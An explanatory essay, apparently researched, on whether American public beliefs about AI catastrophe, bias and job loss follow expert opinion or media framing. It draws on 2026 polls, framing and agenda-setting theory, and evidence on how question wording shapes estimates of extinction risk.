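# Does public understanding of AI risk follow expert disagreement or media framing?

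## What would it mean for the public to follow experts, or the media, on AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as writing, recognizing faces or deciding which loan applicants look safe. People fear harms from AI ranging from an unfairly rejected application to the death of much of humanity. Few people can judge these harms for themselves, and most learn about them from the news. Journalists rely on researchers, executives and officials, and the researchers disagree with one another. Whether public beliefs follow expert judgment or media framing depends on what people believe, what changes their beliefs and what "follow" means. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and may not hold for countries with different media and political parties.

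### Three risks, and four things a poll can measure

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity, usually defined in forecasting studies as at least 10% of people within five years. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. People also worry about job loss and about biased decisions, as when a hiring or lending system treats some groups worse than others because past employers or lenders did. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes catastrophe and immediate harms as competing narratives. Critics of the catastrophe narrative complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI already does.

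People learn about different AI risks in different ways. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so beliefs about one have to rest on arguments and reports. Workers can see AI's effect on jobs directly when colleagues lose theirs. Bias falls between these because it already happens, but a rejected applicant rarely sees how the system treated everybody else.

Poll reports often mix up four things: whether people have heard of a risk (awareness), how much it troubles them (worry), how likely they think it is (estimated probability), and where they rank it against other problems (priority). Communication researchers also use "salience" to mean how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it among their priorities.

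American polls from the fall of 2026 show that people can worry about AI without making it a voting priority. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Within a few weeks, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in the congressional elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top issues, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described another survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. An editor could accurately report from these polls either that most Americans are concerned AI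 could threaten human survival or that voters give other issues higher priority.

None of those percentages is a probability. Someone who is "very concerned" might put the chance of disaster at 1% or at 50%, and a person can reasonably worry a good deal about a 1% chance. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the human species. On this reasoning, a person could think catastrophe unlikely and still worry about it more than about job losses they regard as certain.

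Careful researchers run into the same problem. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms, then realized that the answers might be mixing likelihood with impact. They then asked separately about AI's capability to cause a harm, the likelihood of the harm within ten years, and its impact if it occurred. Experts' answers also change with the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert judgments, with 272 participants. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 when experts picked their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose concerns from the whole list.

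### Framing and agenda setting

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that fully framing a subject involves defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgment and recommending a remedy, though many texts do only some of this. A reporter covering a new AI model might write about scientists losing control of it, blame a race between companies, call the race reckless and suggest a pause. Another reporter could write about the clerks whose work the same model does, blame employers who want to cut their wage bills, and suggest retraining. Every sentence in both articles might be accurate. Much discussion of media framing overlooks Entman's warning that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, because what stands out to readers depends partly on the ideas they already hold.

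There are two kinds of frame, equivalence and emphasis, and the difference matters for any judgment about the public. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, defines equivalence frames as logically equivalent ways of presenting the same information. In the classic example, which Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. 72% chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in deaths, as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, only 22% chose the certain option. A counterpart for AI would be describing the same risk as "a 5% chance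 of catastrophe" or "a 95% chance of no catastrophe".

Emphasis frames highlight different aspects of an issue, as the two reporters did. About nine in ten frames in past political experiments were of this kind, according to a review that Brugman cites. They are closer to what journalists do, but their effects are harder to interpret. When people change their choice between two equivalent descriptions of a disease, they have learned nothing new about the disease, so the wording itself must have swayed them, unless they inferred from it which side the speaker was on. But a reader who sees an article about AI and extinction may learn for the first time that some scientists fear it. If she then raises her estimate of the risk, she may have been swayed by the framing or may have learned from the evidence, and her new estimate alone doesn't show which.

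In agenda setting, the amount of media coverage an issue gets affects how important people consider it. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts serving the town. Across the main issues, the correlation between how much prominent coverage an issue received and how important voters judged it was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

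McCombs and Shaw wrote that this did not prove influence. Voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been covering what readers already cared about. They thought the first explanation unlikely because almost no voters could observe the campaign except through the media, and the second unlikely because other studies had found that journalists and their audiences disagreed widely about what counts as news. The argument about observation applies well to AI catastrophe but poorly to job loss, which people can see at work.

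Later work blurred the line between agenda-setting and framing. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount that agenda-setting researchers moved from studying how prominent an issue is to studying which of its attributes the news emphasizes, which is close to framing. It is clearer to separate the amount of coverage from its content. More stories about AI should raise its priority, while a change in what the stories emphasize should change which AI risk people have in mind and what they want done about it. A person could easily agree with the media about which issues are important but reject how it frames them.

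### Tracking is different from agreement

The public follows experts or the media on AI risk if its beliefs would have been different had that source said something different, with events and everything else unchanged. Two groups can agree without either following the other, by chance or because the same event influenced both. One group can also follow another while disagreeing with it. If the public always estimated twice the risk that experts did, its estimate would never match theirs but would change whenever theirs did.

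Suppose half of all experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 20%, for an average of 10.5%. Suppose also that every member of the public says 10.5%, an estimate no expert holds. The public then matches the experts' average but reflects none of their disagreement.

People might have arrived at 10.5% by listening to experts, since anyone who heard both camps and weighted them equally would give that number. They could just as well have picked it up from a film. A poll taken on a single day can't distinguish these explanations, so we would need to see how the public responds when expert opinion changes. Suppose new research persuades the 20% camp to lower its estimate to 5%, which brings the expert average down to 3%. If the public's answers then fall toward 3%, it becomes a serious possibility that the public is following experts. If the answers stay at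 10.5% after people have had time to hear the news, the earlier match was a coincidence.

People can also know that experts disagree without their probability estimates showing it. Everyone might say 10.5% and add that the experts are split and the figure could be far off. Pollsters would have to ask about that separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did so, surveying the audience of a Harvard talk on AI about probability, confidence and global priority. (The median probability rose from 50% to 70% over the event, among people who had chosen to attend.) Conversely, a spread of public estimates doesn't necessarily show that people know experts disagree. A public divided evenly between 1% and 20% would reproduce the experts' spread perfectly, but perhaps because supporters of each political party had adopted the experts they found congenial.

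### Why "experts or media" is not a clean choice

Hardly anyone outside the field reads surveys of AI researchers, so when the public follows a change in expert opinion, it has usually learned of that change through the media. In that case, the public is following both experts and the media. We can tell the two apart only when coverage and expert opinion diverge, either because researchers revise their estimates and journalists don't report it, or because coverage surges while the estimates stay the same.

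Newsrooms also select which experts the public hears. Price's example is a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, whose editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present risks. The editors had spoken to academics who held that view, and Price grants that there are major figures on both sides. He objects that the editors dismissed as fearmongering a concern shared by other leading scientists, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Price is arguing for a position himself, and an editorial is supposed to take one. Still, a reader who concluded from the editorial that extinction is a distraction would have been following experts whom *Nature* had chosen and whose views it had framed.

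Experts do some of the framing themselves. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison that suits headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also point to a much-cited survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as extinction, a figure that now circulates as "p(doom)". The median is the middle answer, so someone who hears only that number doesn't learn how far apart the other answers were. Entman thought journalists often let the most skillful media manipulators impose their frames on the news, and that the range of published views could narrow to those that powerful people were debating. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news treated going to war immediately and trying sanctions first as the only options, because hardly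 anyone in the political elite was arguing for negotiation.

### Rival explanations

Beliefs about AI may also change for reasons that have little to do with experts or media coverage, such as personal experience. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. Some of these workers may have read about layoffs, and others may have seen AI do their work. If experience is the cause, the rise should be steepest in the occupations where people use AI most, and fear of an AI catastrophe should not rise as well.

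People also take cues from the politicians they support. *Framing Effects*, a survey experiment during a Swiss referendum on immigration policy, found that voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing party attachments, whichever side the message took. In the United States, however, worry about AI crosses party lines, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports only a small Republican lead on which party voters trust to handle it. Party cues could still be influencing opinion, because voters would also agree with each other if their leaders all sounded worried, and this can only be tested properly when the leaders disagree.

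Distrust of AI companies may also shape public views of AI risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. More respondents were concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). Someone who thinks badly of the technology industry may expect the worst of AI without any view on the technical arguments, and would still expect it if every AI researcher became an optimist.

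### Four tests

The easiest test is to compare levels, by checking whether the public and experts give the same average answer. This works only if both groups answered the same question. The 73% who are concerned about human survival can't be compared with an expert probability of 5%, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. Even when the answers do match, the 10.5% example shows that this is weak evidence that the public is tracking experts.

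Matching spread goes further by comparing whole distributions, to see whether the public is as divided as the experts and in the same places. If public opinion clusters where experts are split, people have probably not heard about the split or have averaged the competing views. People may also divide as the experts do because they have heard the debate, or because they have split along party lines.

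Public opinion moving with expert opinion or media coverage over time is closer to what tracking means. Measuring this takes repeated surveys of the public and of experts in unchanged wording, along with a record of coverage. The weakness, which McCombs and Shaw also had to address, is that a dramatic event can move all three at once. Timing helps a little. If experts revised their estimates in spring, and newspapers picked the subject up in fall and the public shifted in fall, coverage mattered at least by carrying the experts' views to the public.

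Experiments can test whether beliefs respond to what people read, while dealing directly with common causes, such as party, that might shape both. Hoes and Gilardi assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, over three studies, to see either no headlines or five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and compared their ratings. Party, occupation and distrust of companies should balance out across randomly assigned groups, so a difference in ratings comes from the headlines. *Real, but Limited*, by Amsalem and Zoizner, combined 138 experiments on political framing and, as its title indicates, found effects of limited size. Experiments show that beliefs can respond when people have just read the material, but at home people may scroll past it or read the opposite an hour later.

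A headline about extinction combines a topic, a tone and often an expert's opinion, so if readers' beliefs shift, either the expert's opinion or the framing could be the cause. To separate the two, researchers have to change only the experts' conclusion in one test and only the presentation in another.

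## What do people believe about AI catastrophe, bias and jobs?

YouGov (2026) asked a single sample of 1,099 American adult citizens about all three risks, online, between March 31 and April 2, 2026. The results can therefore be compared more directly than figures from separate polls, whose questions and samples differ. The survey found that 76% were very or somewhat concerned about "the replacement of human jobs", 65% about "the reinforcement of societal biases", and 45% about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...".

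People also seem surer about jobs. Only 8% answered "not sure" about jobs, compared with 19% about bias and 18% about extinction. Among those who gave an opinion, 84% were concerned about jobs and 80% about bias, so most of the gap between the two comes from people who were unsure about bias. Concern about extinction was still much lower, at 54%.

Americans are more worried about AI deepfakes than about catastrophe, bias or jobs. YouGov had each person rate ten harms from a list of fifteen, and 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio). More than half were very concerned about political propaganda, lost privacy and a decline in human oversight. Jobs ranked eleventh, at 45%, and bias ranked last, at 37%. In a separate question, 18% were very concerned about extinction.

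An October 2025 study by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, found a similar order when 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. Job loss ranked fourth, bias and discrimination tenth, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at everything) thirteenth. The averages were too close for the lower ranks to mean much, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve. Deception and surveillance seem to trouble Americans most, and the argument between catastrophe and immediate harms such as bias leaves them out.

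YouGov, Clearer Thinking and the pollsters who asked about the subject later in 2026 all surveyed Americans, so we can't tell from their figures what people in other countries believe.

### Catastrophe

In September 2026, some of the loudest warnings came from inside the industry. A researcher quit Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down.

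Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The top three answers add up to 63%, so this is almost certainly the poll behind Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which appeared the day *Politico* released the results.

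Both headlines present a judgment about risk as an emotion. Public First's answer options described the size of the risk, and a person who calls it moderate may be neither afraid nor terrified. Landymore also writes that the public is "buying" what AI leaders are saying, but the poll shows only that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% put the warnings down to marketing. Respondents who think Amodei is sincere could still have formed their view of the risk without him, and doubting his motives wouldn't stop someone from worrying.

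Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Part of the gap between the 73% and YouGov's 45% from the spring probably comes from the wording rather than a surge in fear, because it is easier to worry that AI could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

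Quinnipiac made people pick which concerned them more, and 52% chose people misusing AI while 33% chose autonomous agents, so the 33% doesn't include everyone who worries about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many people evidently have both fears and rank misuse higher. That ranking makes sense if they have seen people misuse AI, in scams for instance, but have only read about AI agents getting out of control.

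Somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans treat an AI catastrophe as a serious prospect, rather than just feeling uneasy about it. In Public First's poll, 37% chose one of the two strongest answers. In a poll of registered voters from the early summer, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. None of these pollsters asked for a probability.

### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to three surveys. The majority is largest in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), conducted with Bentley University, and smaller in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fewer people are worried for their own household than for the country, and fewer still for their own job. Konduparty (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll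 on the household question.

| Pollster | Date and sample (2026) | What people expect or worry about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | U.S. adults | AI will reduce the number of U.S. jobs over 10 years | 79% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | AI will lead to fewer U.S. jobs over 20 years | 71% |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2; 1,099 adult citizens | AI will decrease the total number of U.S. jobs | 64% |
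| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | AI will have a negative impact on employment and jobs over 10 years | 58% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Konduparty | June; Americans | AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53% |
| YouGov | Same poll; employed people | AI will decrease the number of jobs in their own industry | 41% |
| YouGov | Same poll; employed people | AI could cost them their job or cut their hours or salary | 36% |
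| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20; 1,330 adults | AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours | 29% |

The last two rows are closer than they look because Annenberg's percentage is of all adults, including the 30% who weren't working. Among those who were working, about 41% were worried, slightly more than in YouGov's poll.

Someone who expects AI to reduce the number of jobs but feels safe in her own could be right about both. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, nine in ten workers would keep theirs. Still, people do seem to think AI's dangers fall mainly on others. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

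Job loss should be the AI risk that people can most easily observe, but few have observed it so far. When YouGov asked people whether they or anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, 74% said no and 13% weren't sure. Only about one in eight reported a case, including 2% who said it had happened to them, yet almost two-thirds of the country expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some people who don't know of a case may have used a chatbot and drawn their own conclusions about their work. But most people who expect job losses can't have got the idea from seeing someone they know lose work to AI, so news coverage, and the economists and executives it quotes, could do much to shape beliefs about jobs too.

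### Bias

Pollsters ask about bias less often than about jobs or extinction, and the word covers more than one complaint. Clearer Thinking distinguished ideological bias, which it defined as AI favoring a political viewpoint, from discrimination, which it defined as AI perpetuating prejudice against certain groups. The two ranked eighth and tenth, too close to say which really ranked higher. A pollster who asks about "bias" without defining it will therefore combine answers from conservatives annoyed by a chatbot's politics with those from people worried about racist lending software.

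More conservative people in the study were slightly less concerned about discrimination by AI, with a correlation of −0.16, but no less concerned about ideological bias. They were also less concerned about AI increasing inequality, with a correlation of −0.22. People's concerns about AI's effects on discrimination and inequality may simply reflect what they already thought about those problems.

YouGov's poll asked about a more concrete decision, choosing job candidates. Half of respondents thought AI was worse at this than professionals, and 12% thought it was better. When asked about bias, 32% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% had little or no trust. Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to have no trust at all in AI to be unbiased (17% compared with 30%), though the exact gap is uncertain because the poll included only 141 Black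 respondents. The difference could arise because people who have met biased employers and loan officers have a lower opinion of the human alternative.

### Worry without priority

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports the poll in which 27% of voters expected extinction. *The Argument*, an online magazine where he directs political data, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

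Expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter prioritized AI. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but didn't make AI a top issue, so only about 2% thought it likely and also made AI a top issue. That means about 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of the other voters. These shares are rough because the percentages are rounded.

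"Don't care" is too strong, because a voter who puts AI third, after rent and a parent's medical bills, cares about it and still counts among the 25%. Americans also back restrictions when someone proposes them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In the *Politico* poll, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored carrying on. In the October Associated Press poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast. A politician could infer from these polls that restricting AI would be popular but that few people would base their vote on it.

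Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI to abortion before 2022. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a higher priority for voters in the same way. If they're right, the warnings of September 2026 shouldn't have changed much, and voters did still rank the economy well ahead of AI before the November elections.

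Alternatively, many of the 27% may not believe in extinction in a way that would guide their behavior. Calling it "likely" in a survey has no consequences for them, and few will have thought about the question before. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, says of public opinion on AI that "nothing is stable or stagnant".

Annenberg's data suggest that this is overstated for AI in general. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and both times asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where random answers would give roughly zero and identical answers would give 1. So Americans have moderately firm attitudes to AI as a whole. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction. Answers to such an unfamiliar question are probably less stable, which would help explain why they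 are so weakly related to voters' priorities.

### Who worries more

People who use AI a lot are less worried about some of its effects. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But similar shares of each group expected a negative impact on jobs (58% of non-users, 59% of light users and 57% of heavy users), although non-users were more likely than heavy users to choose "very negative", by 41% to 26%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also found little difference in overall worry, with 48% of daily users worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

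Concern about AI doesn't seem to depend on how much people say they know about it, either. Clearer Thinking found neither a steady relationship between the two nor a curved one in which concern peaks among people with moderate knowledge. Self-ratings are an imprecise measure, since 70% of Americans told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. The Clearer Thinking study also included only ten self-described experts, far too few to show whether experts differ from everyone else.

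Clearer Thinking tested the effect of information more directly by randomly giving half its participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other half a fuller description with examples. The fuller description of superintelligence, for example, ended with a warning that an AI going off the rails "could mean the end of all life on earth". Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the fuller descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. Travis M. takes this as evidence that more detail doesn't meaningfully raise concern. But with about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, and most participants had probably heard the main arguments already.

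Women are somewhat more worried than men. In YouGov's spring poll, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Income and education divided people more sharply. Among people in households earning at least $100,000, 44% expected positive effects, compared with 24% in households earning under $50,000. The figures were 42% for graduates and 25% for non-graduates. The pattern was similar in a Fox News poll of voters, where 54% of those in higher-income households viewed AI favorably and 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavorably. Higher earners may be more positive because they expect to own shares in the companies that gain, or to do work that AI makes more productive. But Reuters/Ipsos found that worry about job loss in the household was similar among men and women and across education levels.

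Polls conflict on whether younger people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same as those aged 30 to 64, compared with 63% of over-65s. Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs in the March Quinnipiac University Poll, and in a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* in May, young adults were more likely to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on. But in a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, also in May, younger people were somewhat less likely to foresee job losses. In Gallup's survey, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 foresaw job losses, compared with 75% of under-30s.

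Annenberg's figures suggest that some of the confusion arises because people view employment in general differently from their own jobs. Young adults were the most pessimistic about employment in general, with 69% expecting harm. But only about a third of working adults under 30 were worried about their own jobs, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49. Workers in their thirties and forties may have more to lose, such as a salary that pays a mortgage. Pew found that more than half of both the under-30s and the over-65s were more concerned than excited about AI. Since the over-65s expect the least damage to jobs, something other than work must be worrying them.

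Clearer Thinking put many of these traits into a single regression, a statistical model that predicted each person's average concern from twelve traits, including age, gender, education, income, social class, self-rated knowledge, politics and religion. Together they explained 8% of the variation in concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had effects worth mentioning, and both were small. Knowing all twelve traits would reduce the typical error in guessing a stranger's concern by about 4%, compared with guessing the national average every time. Even that may overstate how well the traits predict concern, because twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3% of the variation by chance in a sample this small.

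In the study's data, people who worried about any one of the 16 harms tended to worry about the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers. Some of this may come from respondents who choose high numbers on every scale, but it also suggests that many people have one general feeling about AI, which they apply to extinction, bias and jobs alike. The public mostly doesn't treat catastrophe and immediate harms as competing concerns, unlike the experts who argue over whether the first distracts from the second.

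The 8% is evidence that worry about AI doesn't depend mainly on age, class or party. Party may have become more important since October 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that, in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about this. The regression can't show whether people get their views from the media or from experts, because Clearer Thinking didn't ask what news people followed or which experts they had heard of. It also can't explain why concern is high, because it only explains differences between people. If a year of alarming headlines had raised everybody's concern by the same amount, those differences would not have changed.

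## How much do the answers depend on the wording of the question?

In April 2023, pollsters could have reported that either 46% or 4% of Americans took extinction from AI seriously, depending on which question they used. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens between April 7 and 11, and Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 adults on April 21. Both asked about the risk in more than one way.

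| Pollster | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat likely that AI will end the human race, with no deadline | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
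| Rethink Priorities | AI is the single most likely cause of extinction, out of a short list | 4% |

Opinion can't have changed that much in two weeks. Some of the gap comes from deadlines. YouGov's question had none, so a person who answered "likely" may have been thinking of the distant future. In the Rethink Priorities poll, shortening the deadline from 50 years to 10 cut the share by more than half.

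The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to likelihood, impact or anxiety. To measure worry separately, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in their daily lives about negative effects of any kind from AI. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, even though YouGov's question covered just one harm.

Even the 4% doesn't show how many people would have thought of AI unprompted, because Rethink Priorities gave them a list that included it. Measuring that requires an open-ended question, such as "What do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?"

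### Lists and broad categories

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI came fifth, at 16%, far behind nuclear war at 55%. The question measures how people rank the causes, not how likely they think each one is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are each more likely, would leave AI out, while someone who thinks every cause is very unlikely might still choose AI.

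The limit of three choices probably wasn't why most people left out AI. The percentages add up to about 2.3 choices for each person who named a cause, so many respondents could have added AI but didn't.

Naming a specific danger also seems to raise concern. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. A likely reason is that most people can picture a nuclear war, while "the end of the human race" brings nothing particular to mind.

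Something similar may have happened with AI in 2026. Between February 18 and March 1, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, 45% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI doing so. Taken literally, the first question should have drawn more concern, because it covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Chance could account for much of the four-point gap, but there is no sign that the broader question drew more concern.

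### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Asking people for a number may not solve these problems, even though 5% means the same to everybody. The most striking evidence of this comes from a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In this 2022 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to estimate the chances of various disasters and try to persuade one another. The institute published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

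Ezra Karger, who led the work, describes the public survey in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

The team then asked the same people again, after showing them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The often-repeated drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million therefore refers to extinction from any cause, not AI specifically, though the AI estimate fell almost as steeply.

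The new estimate for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower than the old one. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government that believed the old estimate would make preventing extinction one of its main tasks, but if it believed the new one, it would put more urgent problems first.

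Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, besides the change in examples, the second version asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. They disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that people usually see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in elections, and see odds used for tiny chances, as in lotteries. Another thought the examples would have more influence and proposed a test that would show one group examples of very unlikely events in percentages and another group examples of fairly common events in odds. The original survey changed both together, so it can't show which mattered more.

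Either explanation involves anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. A list that includes events with a chance of one in many millions makes tiny numbers seem like reasonable answers. But a percentage scale also influences answers. The smallest whole number above zero is 1%, so a person who thinks extinction possible but extremely unlikely will often write 1%. To express a chance of one in a million, she would have to write 0.0001%, and few people think in such figures. In an earlier survey that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%.

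The median in that survey was about 15%, against 2% in the tournament's survey, although both asked about extinction from AI by 2100. High answers can also be unreliable, because some people write 50% when they mean "it could go either way" or "I have no idea". If 70 people out of 100 say 1% and the other 30 say 50% because they don't know, the average is almost 16%. The median stays at 1%, which is one reason forecasting researchers prefer it, but it would also rise if enough people used 50% in this way.

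Even a carefully chosen number can be hard to interpret. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%. Many people who consider themselves alarmed would give a lower figure.

The answer of 1 in 15 million does not show that percentages had obscured the public's real belief. When Karger's team removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose whichever was now the lowest. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms the survey offered. Most people probably hold a vague belief like this and turn it into a number only when asked.

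Morris and the institute (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat the chance of a very unlikely event as zero, but give it too much weight once somebody asks about it. A survey that asks about extinction may therefore create some of the belief it measures.

Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was only one person's answer to one question, and Karger says he doesn't know whether examples help on average. But researchers can test different ways of asking on risks like these, whose true rates are known,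 and then use the most accurate one to ask about extinction.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed between the two versions of the public survey. It was two-fifths in the first and half in the second. People's idea of how AI compares with other dangers may therefore be much steadier than any number they give for AI.

### Agreement and preambles

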